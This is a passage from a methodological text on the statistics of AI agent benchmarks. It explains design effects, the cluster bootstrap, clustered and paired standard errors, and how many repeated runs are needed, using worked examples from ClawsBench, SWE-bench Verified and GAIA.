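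On benchmark B from the section on run noise, the agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. With 20 tasks and five repeats, the 100 results are five identical copies of the same 20. The sample size is therefore 20, and the standard error of the average is √(0.25/20), or 11.2 points. Using 100 as the sample size gives 5 points, less than half the true value.

On benchmark A, where every task has a success probability of 0.5, 100 runs are as informative as 100 independent coin tosses. Real agents fall between these extremes.

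### The variance of the average

As in the section on split-half reliability, a task score averaged over k runs has variance T + W/k, where T is the between-task variance and W is the run noise. The benchmark average is the mean of n task scores. If the tasks are independent of each other, its variance is that of one task score divided by n:

variance of the average = (T + W/k) / n.

Running each task more times shrinks only the W/k part, while adding tasks shrinks both parts. Even with unlimited repeats, T/n remains because the benchmark includes only some of the possible tasks.

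If each of the n × k runs used a different task, the variance would be (T + W)/(nk). Dividing the first variance by the second gives

(kT + W) / (T + W) = 1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, T/(T + W). This ratio is the design effect. An evaluator who treats the runs as independent gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of its square root.

### From villages to tasks

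The design effect comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish made it a standard tool in the 1960s. Interviewers save travel by questioning several people in each of a few villages, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the fifth interview in a village adds less information than the first. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, define the design effect as the variance of the average when members of a group are correlated, divided by its variance when everyone is independent. Kish and Frankel call the increase from clustering "often severe". In an agent benchmark, tasks correspond to villages and runs to the people interviewed.

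The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. It is the number of runs, each on a different task, that would give an equally precise average. The table shows the effective sample size for a benchmark with 20 tasks.

| Intraclass correlation | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 30 repeats | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 600 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 20 | 50 | 73 | 80 |
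| 0.5 | 20 | 33 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The last column is n/ρ. At an intraclass correlation of 0.75, 20 tasks give no more information than 27 independent runs, however many times each task is repeated.

### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample by drawing new samples from the data already collected. The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups, which here means tasks with all their runs:

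1. Draw n tasks at random from the n tasks in the benchmark, with replacement, so that a task can come up several times or not at all.
2. Each time a task comes up, include every one of its runs.
3. Average the results.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, typically 10,000.
5. Sort the averages. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95 per cent interval.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks five times each and passes them 0, 2, 3, 5 and 5 times. The task scores are 0, 40, 60, 100 and 100 per cent, which average 60. A cluster bootstrap draws whole tasks with replacement, so one draw might produce tasks 2, 5, 2, 1 and 4. Task 2 counts twice, with all five of its runs each time, and task 3 drops out. The scores are then 40, 100, 40, 0 and 100 per cent, which average 56. Another draw, of tasks 5, 4, 4, 3 and 5, averages 92.

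Five tasks give 3,125 possible draws, few enough to count them all. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles across these draws are 28 and 92 per cent. Treating the 25 runs as independent gives an interval of 41 to 79 per cent, a little over half as wide.

The number of bootstrap draws affects only the precision of the computed percentiles. In *Prediction or Persistence?*, a study of video-prediction models, Maheshwari (2026) repeated a cluster bootstrap with eight random seeds. With 10,000 draws, the ends of the intervals moved by about 0.03 percentage points, and Maheshwari considers 2,000 draws defensible. Small benchmarks have wider intervals, so their ends move more. For an interval that extends 20 points either side of the estimate, 10,000 draws fix each end to within about 0.3 points, and 1,000 draws to within about 0.8.

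When some runs crash, tasks can end up with unequal numbers of runs, and the evaluator has to decide whether each task or each run counts equally. Li and colleagues average each task's repeats first and then resample the task averages, so a task with four surviving runs counts as much as one with five. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, count every run equally. They tested whether a prewritten plan helps agents serve simulated shop customers, comparing 265 pairs of runs from four models on 23 tasks. Each time they draw a task, they include all of its pairs from all four models. The plans raised success by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.2 to 13.4.

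Other 2026 papers on agents also resample whole tasks. Yu and colleagues explain that attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, computes its leaderboard intervals by resampling 14 tasks rather than individual trials. The same reasoning applies to turns within a run. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents carry out long data analyses and receive a score for each turn. Turns from one task are not independent, so when the benchmark reports accuracy on a particular kind of turn, it resamples tasks and keeps every turn of that kind from each.

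### Resampling runs, tasks or both

Resampling the 25 runs in the example individually gives roughly the 41 to 79 interval again. This bootstrap separates runs of the same task, so a draw almost never contains five copies of a bad result, and the averages vary too little. Bootstrapping therefore does not by itself prevent an overly narrow interval.

A two-stage version first draws tasks and then, within each drawn task, draws k of its runs with replacement. It looks more thorough, since the benchmark has two sources of luck and the procedure has two stages. But the observed task scores already contain run noise, so the first stage captures both. The second stage adds most of the run noise again, and the variance becomes about

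(T + W/k + (W/k) × (k − 1)/k) / n.

With five repeats, the second stage counts 80 per cent of the run noise twice. The effect on the interval's width depends on the intraclass correlation. If all tasks have the same success probability, the interval is 34 per cent too wide. At a correlation of 0.35, the single-run reliability of unsafe actions in the ClawsBench pilot, it is about 10 per cent too wide, and at 0.75 only about 2 per cent. With one run per task, the second stage has no effect.

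Papers use the name "cluster bootstrap" for both versions, so a reader comparing intervals across papers has to check which steps each one used. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) simulates groups of agents playing cooperation games. For repeated simulations, it uses a "Cluster bootstrap" that resamples simulations and then agents within each one.

### The clustered standard error

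Clustered standard errors can replace the resampling with a formula. Economists and other social scientists have long used them, and Miller (2024) brought them to language model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The formula starts from the variance for independent results and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group, here the runs of one task. Each term is the product of the two results' differences from the overall average. If runs of a task tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the runs are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

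When every task has the same number of runs, all this simplifies to

√(sum over tasks of (task score − average)²) / n.

In the five-task example, the squared distances add up to 0.72, so the standard error is √0.72/5, or 17 percentage points. The interval is 27 to 93 per cent, almost the same as the bootstrap's 28 to 92. They agree because this formula gives exactly the standard deviation that the bootstrap averages would have with unlimited draws.

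Miller's examples concern groups of different questions, not repeated runs. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in several languages. The intraclass correlations in the table are back-calculated from Miller's standard errors. They are approximate for DROP and RACE-H because the number of questions varies between passages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, independent | Standard error, clustered | Intraclass correlation (derived) |
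|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.28 |

When a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and computing the standard error across those averages, which gives the same result as clustering by question. Miller also warns against pooling all the answers into one sample.

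Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, which is reasonable for a plain average over a few hundred tasks. In other cases, the bootstrap is useful because it works unchanged for measures whose uncertainty has no convenient formula, such as a ratio or a median, and because its intervals can be asymmetric. In ClawsBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with both kinds of help on OpenClaw had an unsafe action rate of 13 per cent, with an interval from 3 to 27 per cent, 10 points below the estimate and 14 above. Neither the bootstrap nor a formula is reliable with very few tasks, a problem covered in a later section.

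Evaluators no longer need to write either method themselves. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that reads a table of results and has a function, cluster_ci, that resamples whole groups. In a test on 200 synthetic datasets, the library's 95 per cent bootstrap intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Users still have to choose the right function, because the library's standard intervals for pass/fail data assume that results are independent.

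Chandrahas cites Miller for the claim that repeated sampling of one item can make the correct standard error more than three times the naive one. Miller's figure of 3.05 comes from DROP, where the grouped results are different questions about one passage rather than repeated runs of one item. The same mathematics applies to repeated runs, but the ratio depends on the number of runs per task and the intraclass correlation of the agent's results.

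### The ClawsBench intervals

Li and colleagues used the cluster bootstrap for every interval in ClawsBench, with 10,000 draws over the 20 non-safety tasks or the 24 safety tasks, depending on the metric. They justified the method with the pilot's intraclass correlation of 0.48, which showed that runs of the same task were far from independent.

With both kinds of help on OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a task success rate of 56 per cent, with a reported interval of 36 to 75. If the 100 runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.56 × 0.44/100), or 5.0 percentage points, and the interval would be about 46 to 66.

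The design effect can be recovered from the two widths:

1. The reported interval is 39 points wide. Dividing by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 9.9 points.
2. That is twice the 5.0 points for independent runs, so the design effect is 2², or about 4.
3. Setting 1 + 4ρ equal to 4.02, the unrounded value, gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.75.

Because Li and colleagues rounded the interval to whole percentage points, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.81. With a design effect of 4, the 100 runs give about as much information as 25 independent runs, only five more than the number of tasks. An evaluator who ignored the grouping of runs by task would report 46 to 66 as a 95 per cent interval, but intervals built that way would contain the average over similar tasks only about two thirds of the time.

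Using the pilot's 0.48 in the design effect formula would also have been a mistake. It gives a design effect of 2.9 and an interval of about 39 to 73, which is too narrow because Sonnet's results varied less between runs than the pilot agent's. The cluster bootstrap avoids this problem by using each condition's own data.

The next table applies the same calculation to all six models with both kinds of help on OpenClaw. The design effects for unsafe actions are less precise because their intervals are narrower, so rounding affects them more.

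| Model | Task success | Reported interval | If runs were independent (derived) | Design effect (derived) | Design effect, unsafe actions (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 42 to 82 | 54 to 72 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 41 to 78 | 50 to 70 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 38 to 77 | 48 to 68 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 36 to 75 | 46 to 66 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
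| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 34 to 72 | 43 to 63 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 21 to 57 | 29 to 49 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4's reported interval of 34 to 72 contains the measured rates of all six models. An interval that treated the runs as independent would exclude Flash-Lite's 39 per cent and suggest a clear gap between the two models. But checking whether one model's rate falls inside another's interval is a poor test of whether they differ, because all six attempted the same tasks. The next section describes a better test.

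Li and colleagues' method gives an interval of the right width for a claim about similar tasks, or a slightly too narrow one with only 20 tasks. They call the method conservative, but its interval is too wide only for a claim about these particular tasks, where Sonnet's standard error from run noise was 2.5 points. Treating runs as independent gives a standard error of 5.0 points, which is wrong for both claims.

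### False precision from extra runs

The error grows as an evaluator adds repeats. Milletarì and Kundu show this with a simulation in which the correct answer is known. They gave each of 20 tasks a success probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then generated 100 pass/fail runs per task. They computed the average and two standard errors from each task's first 20 runs.

Grouping the 400 runs by task and pooling them as if they were independent both gave an average of 48 per cent, but the standard error was 7.3 points with grouping and 2.5 with pooling. Variation between runs of the same task alone accounted for 2.0 points. As the number of runs per task increased from 2 to 100, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, while the grouped one levelled off because the benchmark still had only 20 tasks.

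If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the between-task variance is 1/12 and the run noise is 1/6. Putting these into the formulas above gives the values to expect from such a simulation. The last column is the share of pooled "95 per cent" intervals that would contain the true average over similar tasks.

| Runs per task | Correct standard error (derived) | Pooled standard error (derived) | Pooled intervals that contain the true average (derived) |
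|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 points | 7.9 points | 91% |
| 5 | 7.6 points | 5.0 points | 80% |
| 20 | 6.8 points | 2.5 points | 53% |
| 100 | 6.5 points | 1.1 points | 26% |

Going from 5 runs per task to 100 makes the pooled interval more than four times narrower, but the average becomes only slightly more accurate. As a result, the pooled interval misses the true score more often.

### A formula that still appears in published advice

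Mustahsan and colleagues, whose GAIA experiments earlier sections described, recommend reporting a confidence interval with every score. The formula they print for n tasks and k runs is

standard error = √(μ(1 − μ) / (nk)),

which is the one for independent runs. Later in the same paper, when they discuss how to split a budget, they give the correct variance, with separate terms for tasks and runs.

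The paper's tables use the correct formula rather than the printed one, which would give much narrower intervals. For example, GPT-5 scored 44.2 per cent on GAIA Level 3, from 64 runs of each of 26 questions. The table gives an interval of 28.1 to 60.4, almost seven times as wide as the 41.8 to 46.6 that the printed formula would give. Five of the six intervals in the main GAIA table match a calculation from the published between-task variances. The sixth, for GPT-5 on Level 1, extends 9.4 points either side of the score, but the published variance implies about 11.8.

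*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that tune the settings of machine learning systems, errs in the other direction by understating what its intervals cover. It ran some agents only once per task, computed intervals by resampling tasks, and warns that these intervals reflect only the choice of tasks, not variation between runs. But setting k to 1 in the variance formula gives (T + W)/n, so the spread of single-run scores already includes ordinary run noise. Single runs only prevent an evaluator from separating that noise from variation between tasks.

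### Groups of tasks

The derivation assumed that tasks are independent, which often isn't true either. A benchmark's builders may write one template and fill in different names and dates to make ten tasks, or take several bugs from one code repository. An agent that misunderstands the template or can't install the repository's software fails every task in that group.

A few ClawsBench tasks may have correlated results. Judging by their names, two of its 20 non-safety tasks require a leaderboard of Slack reactions, and two others require calendar changes based on published amendments to an event. An agent that succeeds at one task in either pair will probably succeed at the other.

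The design effect applies again at this level. If tasks come in groups of m and the scores of two tasks in a group have correlation c, the variance of the average grows by a further factor of

1 + (m − 1)c.

If all 20 tasks came in pairs with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1.5 times as large, and Sonnet's interval would widen from 36–75 to roughly 32–80. The evaluator would have to resample the ten pairs, keeping both tasks in each pair and all ten runs of each task.

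In Milletarì and Kundu's real data, the standard error depends strongly on which level is treated as a sample. Before fine-tuning, their agent's average in the five business areas they tested ranged from 45.7 per cent in consulting to 64.0 per cent in retail. Treating the areas as fixed and the tasks as a sample gives the overall average a standard error of about 1.5 points. Treating the five areas themselves as a sample of business work gives about 3.3 points, though this is a rough estimate because it rests on five numbers.

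The unit to resample depends on how someone would build the benchmark again from scratch. If they would pick different repositories and then take several bugs from each, the unit is the repository. All the tasks in a repository then stay together, along with every model's runs on them.

When it isn't obvious at which level to resample, an evaluator can compute the interval at several levels and see where it stops widening. Maheshwari did this for 27,000 trials in which a model had to pick the true continuation of a video clip from 11 candidates. Each trial came from a continuous stretch of household activity, each stretch came from a video, and each video came from a person. The table shows the half-width of the 95 per cent interval for each of three models' accuracy, in percentage points.

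| Unit resampled | Number of units | V-JEPA 2.1 | V-JEPA 2 (ViT-L) | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 27,000 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Stretch of activity | 4,425 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Video | 704 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Person | 352 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

For V-JEPA 2.1, resampling videos instead of trials more than doubles the width of the interval, and resampling people instead of videos adds only another 6 per cent. Maheshwari therefore resampled videos. With 352 people, resampling people would have been at least as safe and would have changed the interval little. The same grouping hardly affects the interval for DINO-WM, whose accuracy was close to chance, so a level of grouping that seems to make little difference for one agent may matter for another.

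Resampling at a higher level leaves fewer groups, and with too few the interval becomes unreliable. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which resamples 15 business cases, found that the coverage of its intervals was already somewhat below 95 per cent. With a single group, there is nothing to resample. The study of cooperation games ran most of its simulations only once per condition and resampled individual agents instead. Those agents had played against each other, so the intervals don't include variation between simulations.

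Some groups are chosen deliberately rather than sampled. ClawsBench covers five office services because its builders wanted those five, and a second version would presumably cover them again. Such groups are strata, and the usual method is to resample tasks separately within each one. *AgentHPOBench* does this for its research categories, so every draw has the same number of tasks from each category as the real benchmark. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for survey researchers, explains that clustering generally makes estimates less precise (a higher design effect) and stratification makes them more precise. Treating repositories as strata when they are a sample would therefore make the interval too narrow.

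## Claims about these tasks, about similar tasks, and about two agents

The cluster bootstrap treats a benchmark's tasks as a sample, so its interval is for the agent's average on similar tasks. An evaluator may instead want to estimate the agent's true average on the benchmark's own tasks, or the difference between two agents that attempted the same tasks. These estimates have different variances, so an interval that is right for one can be several times too wide or too narrow for another.

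As before, n is the number of tasks, k the repeats per task, T the between-task variance and W the run noise. For two agents A and B, let D be the variance across tasks of the gap between their success probabilities. D is zero if A beats B by the same amount on every task.

| Claim | Variance of the estimate | With unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's true average on exactly these tasks | W/(nk) | 0 |
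| The agent's average on similar tasks | (T + W/k)/n | T/n |
| The difference between A and B on exactly these tasks | (W_A + W_B)/(nk) | 0 |
| The difference between A and B on similar tasks | (D + (W_A + W_B)/k)/n | D/n |

ClawsBench gives a task success interval of 36 to 75 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw with both kinds of help. That interval is for the agent's average on similar tasks. For its true average on the 20 tasks tested, run noise alone gives an interval of about 51 to 61 per cent. With 100 repeats per task instead of five, this narrower interval would shrink to about 55 to 57 per cent, while the interval for similar tasks would still be about 37 to 75 per cent.

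### 60,000 runs of 500 fixed tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary across repeated runs of the same tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 issues from open-source projects and uses automated tests to check whether the agent's change works. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on every task. In the next table, a round is one run of all 500 tasks, and the standard deviation measures how much a configuration's ten round scores vary.

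| Model and harness | Average, usual temperature | Standard deviation | Average, temperature 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 points | 16.4% | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 22.3% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 20.4% | 1.0 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 19.2% | 1.5 points |
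| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 63.8% | 1.6 points |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 points | 35.4% | 1.7 points |

Across ten rounds, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The widest gap came from Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0, which scored 60.6 per cent in one round and 66.6 per cent in another.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six pairs and rose in the other four, though rises of this size could be due to chance. The setting mainly made runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs moved from the 5th token to the 56th. The setting also lowered that agent's score by 11 points.

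Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it can turn run noise into between-task variance. In Miller's example, success probabilities on a true/false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and temperature 0 turns each into a certain pass or a certain fail. Run noise disappears, but between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The score on these exact questions becomes perfectly repeatable, but the estimate for similar questions is less precise than it could have been with repeated runs at the original temperature.

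The standard deviation of a round score should equal √(W/n), where W is the run noise and n is the number of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points over 500 tasks implies a W of about 0.11, half the total variance. This fits the agent's other results in the same configuration. It solved 52.9 per cent of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5 per cent all five times, so more than a third of the tasks gave mixed results.

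When the score from one round has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two rounds by the same agent differ by at least two points about a third of the time. A paper that reports a two-point improvement from one round of each version therefore gives little evidence that the new version is better, even on the same 500 tasks.

### The repeats needed to detect an improvement

Bjarnason and colleagues used these standard deviations to tabulate the number of repeats needed per agent. They assumed a significance threshold of p < 0.05 and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement (80 per cent power).

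| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is

repeats = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of a round score and Δ is the improvement. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold, the 0.84 sets the power, and the 2 allows for noise in both agents' scores. For an improvement of two points and a standard deviation of 1.5:

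1. 2.80 × 1.5 / 2 = 2.1
2. 2.1² = 4.41
3. 2 × 4.41 = 8.82, which rounds up to 9.

Halving the improvement to one point quadruples the result to 35.3, which rounds up to 36 repeats. With 500 tasks per repeat, the two agents need 36,000 runs in total.

The table applies only to benchmarks of this size. With the same run noise but 20 tasks, the standard deviation of a round score would be 7.5 points instead of 1.5, and detecting a two-point improvement would take about 220 repeats.

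It also applies only to these tasks. The formula includes σ, which comes from run noise, but not D, the variance across tasks of the gap between two agents' success probabilities. Suppose that gap has a standard deviation of 20 points, so D is 0.04. If the true gap on similar tasks is two points, nine repeats of 500 tasks would detect it about 42 per cent of the time, not 80. Unlimited repeats would raise that to 61 per cent, and only more tasks could raise it further.

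The same limit applies to a single agent's score. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, ten repeats give a margin of ±0.9 points for these 500 tasks and about ±3.1 points for similar tasks. With 100 repeats, the margins would be ±0.3 and ±3.0 points.

### Intervals that show repeat variation only

Some benchmarks publish intervals that apply only to their own tasks. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 85 tasks in which an agent repairs scientific simulation code or rewrites a missing part of it. They limited each run to one hour and obtained at least three valid runs of every task for 14 of the models. Their 95 per cent intervals describe variation between runs "on the fixed test set".

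To build such an interval, an evaluator keeps every task and resamples the runs within each one, the reverse of the cluster bootstrap. With few repeats the interval is too narrow, because the variance among k resampled runs is on average only (k − 1)/k of the run noise. It is about 18 per cent too narrow with three runs per task and about 11 per cent with five. The evaluator can avoid this by computing W with k − 1 in the denominator and using √(W/(nk)).

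Astra scored 63.1 per cent, and its first three runs disagreed on eight of the 85 tasks. Three runs of a task with pass probability p disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), so W, the mean of p(1 − p) across tasks, is about (8/85)/3, or 0.03. With three repeats, the interval is about 61 to 65 per cent for a claim about these 85 tasks, but 53 to 73 per cent for a claim about similar tasks.

Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 67.1 per cent, but Geng and colleagues counted only one run per task for it and gave no interval. With one run per task, an interval can be calculated only for similar tasks, and it would be about 57 to 77 per cent. Geng and colleagues warn against treating the order of the top models as established.

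Their choice of interval is defensible, because it is hard to say what larger set of tasks the 85 represent. The team selected them partly for difficulty, and they come from only five families of scientific software, two of which supply 64 of the tasks. But someone who wants an agent for a different simulation code will probably assume that the narrow intervals apply to that code too.

### Whether the similar tasks exist

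Benchmark builders rarely draw tasks at random. They write tasks they find interesting, keep those with a checkable outcome, and often discard those that are too easy. Miller's derivation assumes that questions are drawn at random from a larger set, which he describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Critics can fairly ask what an interval for the average of such a set means.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a guide to evaluating language models that select abstracts for literature reviews, objects that if a model has classified every abstract found for a review, the evaluator has the complete population and not a sample. According to the guide, such a study may omit confidence intervals, but one that reports them should specify the population they apply to. Sampling abstracts adds no uncertainty in that case, but run noise still does if the model might classify the same abstract differently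 on another run.

In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) makes a related argument for agents and models run many times on one benchmark. Repeating the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. Ye considers the fixed benchmark the right target for reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection such as an item bank. For broader questions, such as whether a training method narrows what models can solve, Ye accepts that the larger population of problems is usually the right target.

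Even when a claim covers only the tasks in a benchmark, readers generalise it to similar tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that accounting for run noise alone is enough only if the specific questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a list of famous unsolved problems. In most evaluations, the questions are a way to measure an ability.

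In an example from Wang with no run noise, one model answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and another answers 52. The second model is certainly better on these questions. But if the builders could have written a different 100 questions, and the two models' correct answers are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of about seven questions. The two-question lead is then almost no evidence about which model is better at answering such questions.

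Both sides are right about different uses of the score. The population interval describes a vaguely defined population, but dropping it doesn't remove the uncertainty for someone who applies the score to other tasks. The interval is more useful when treated as a statement about tasks the same builders might have produced by the same process. For ClawsBench, those would be more tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, and Li and colleagues warn that unsafe action rates could differ on ordinary office work. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

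Real uncertainty about other work is therefore usually larger than even the wider interval indicates, partly because tasks can share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions generated from templates. For 100 questions, ten from each of ten sources, the usual formula gave a standard error of about 3.4 points, but scores on different draws had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. As the questions came from fewer sources, the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99 to 54 per cent.

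The fixed interval is right when the score will be used for the same tasks again. For example, a team might rerun its own test set after each product change, or a company's benchmark might contain every procedure its agent will handle. The wider interval is right when the agent will face tasks that aren't in the benchmark, as is the case for most people who use a benchmark to choose a model.

Some evaluations fall in between because they run only part of a finite set. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat the full benchmark as the population and choose which questions to ask. If an evaluator runs a random n of N tasks, the contribution of task sampling to the variance is about

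(T/n) × (1 − n/N).

This is zero if the evaluator runs every task, and approaches T/n as the set grows. Mustahsan and colleagues ran 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions, so the task-sampling variance for a claim about all 824 is still 94 per cent of T/n.

### Why pairing makes repeats more valuable

If two agents attempt the same tasks, a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task, then average the differences. This is a paired comparison. The shared difficulty cancels, leaving

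D = T_A + T_B − 2 × the covariance of the two agents' success probabilities.

Without pairing, the variance of the difference contains the whole of T_A + T_B. Miller gives an equivalent formula for published results, where r is the correlation between the two agents' task scores:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Pairing does not remove run noise, because luck in one agent's runs is independent of luck in the other's. Run noise therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining variance, so repeats reduce the standard error more than they would for a single agent.

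The next table shows this for 20 tasks and two agents, each with a between-task variance of 0.125 and a run noise of 0.125. Their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, so D is 0.025. All entries are standard errors in percentage points.

| Repeats per task | One agent, similar tasks | Difference, unpaired | Difference, paired, similar tasks | Difference, exactly these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
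| 1 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 7.9 | 11.2 | 3.5 | 0 |

Running each task five times instead of once reduces the standard error of one agent's score by 23 per cent, but nearly halves the standard error of the paired difference between two agents. An evaluator who chooses the number of repeats by looking only at individual agents' scores would therefore run too few to compare two agents.

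Wang measured these components for more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's score, as in the first row of the table. Run noise typically contributed more to the paired difference than variation between questions did. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the question component was typically less than half the size of the run-noise component.

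HumanEval has 164 programming questions. For models that solve about half of them, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison needs an 11-point gap to reach p < 0.05. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding enough repeats to average out the run noise reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing helps most when the agents are similar, such as two versions of one model. One of Wang's examples compares the SWE-bench Verified results of two models trained from the same starting point. Their paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive stages of training raised this to 3.5. Repeats help less when the agents are good at different tasks, because D is larger.

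### The ClawsBench significance tests

Li and colleagues compared models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is also paired by task:

1. For each task, subtract one model's average over its repeats from the other's.
2. Discard the tasks with no difference, and rank the rest by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign.
3. Add up the ranks of the differences that favour the first model.
4. Compare the total with the totals that random signs would produce. The p-value is the chance of a total at least as lopsided.

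The test counts each task once and treats the tasks as a sample, so its result concerns similar tasks.

Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on three metrics takes 45 tests. With that many tests, a few would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if all the models were equally good. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 45, the next by 44 and so on, and stopping at the first product above 0.05.

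No pair of models differed significantly after correction for 45 comparisons. The strongest result for task success was Claude Opus 4.6's 24-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a p-value of 0.006 before correction and 0.27 after it. The result would have been significant if Li and colleagues had planned only this one comparison.

The tests were unlikely to separate the models. With 45 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0011 for any difference to be significant. A signed-rank test on m differing tasks can't give an exact p-value below 2/2^m, so at least 11 of the 20 non-safety tasks would have to differ, all in the same direction. Tasks that both models always pass or always fail don't count towards the 11. If the paired standard error is 6.1 points, as in the table above, the true gap would need to be about 25 points for an 80 per cent chance of getting a p-value that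 low.

The result is therefore not evidence that the models are equally good. On these 20 tasks, Opus scored 10 points more than GPT-5.4. Run noise gives that difference a standard error of roughly 3.3 points, so the interval is about 3 to 17 points. Opus was very probably better on these tasks, but ClawsBench can't show that it would be better on similar ones.

The same number of tasks was enough to detect a much larger effect. Adding skills and the meta prompt raised task success in all 11 combinations of model and harness, with every corrected p-value below 0.005.

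In one other test, Li and colleagues compared tasks that involve one office service with tasks that involve several, using conditions instead of tasks as the sample. The success rate was 23 points higher for single-service tasks overall, and it was higher in 28 of the 33 conditions (p < 0.001). But all 33 conditions used the same seven multi-service and 13 single-service tasks. The small p-value shows that these seven tasks were harder than these 13 for many agents. One of the seven is the on-call rota task, which no agent solved.

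To make a claim about multi-service tasks in general, one would have to treat the 20 tasks as the sample. If the tasks' average success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 23-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points, and its confidence interval includes zero. Li and colleagues caution that their multi-service tasks may be harder because they are more complex rather than because they involve several services.

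### A gap of 0.093 ± 0.011

A reader can easily mistake one claim for another in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of Qwen-3.8-27b before and after fine-tuning. On the 104 booking tasks of their benchmark, Thinkingbox, the average success rate rose from 0.534 ± 0.033 to 0.627 ± 0.035, where each ± gives one standard error. The same table lists the difference as 0.093 ± 0.011.

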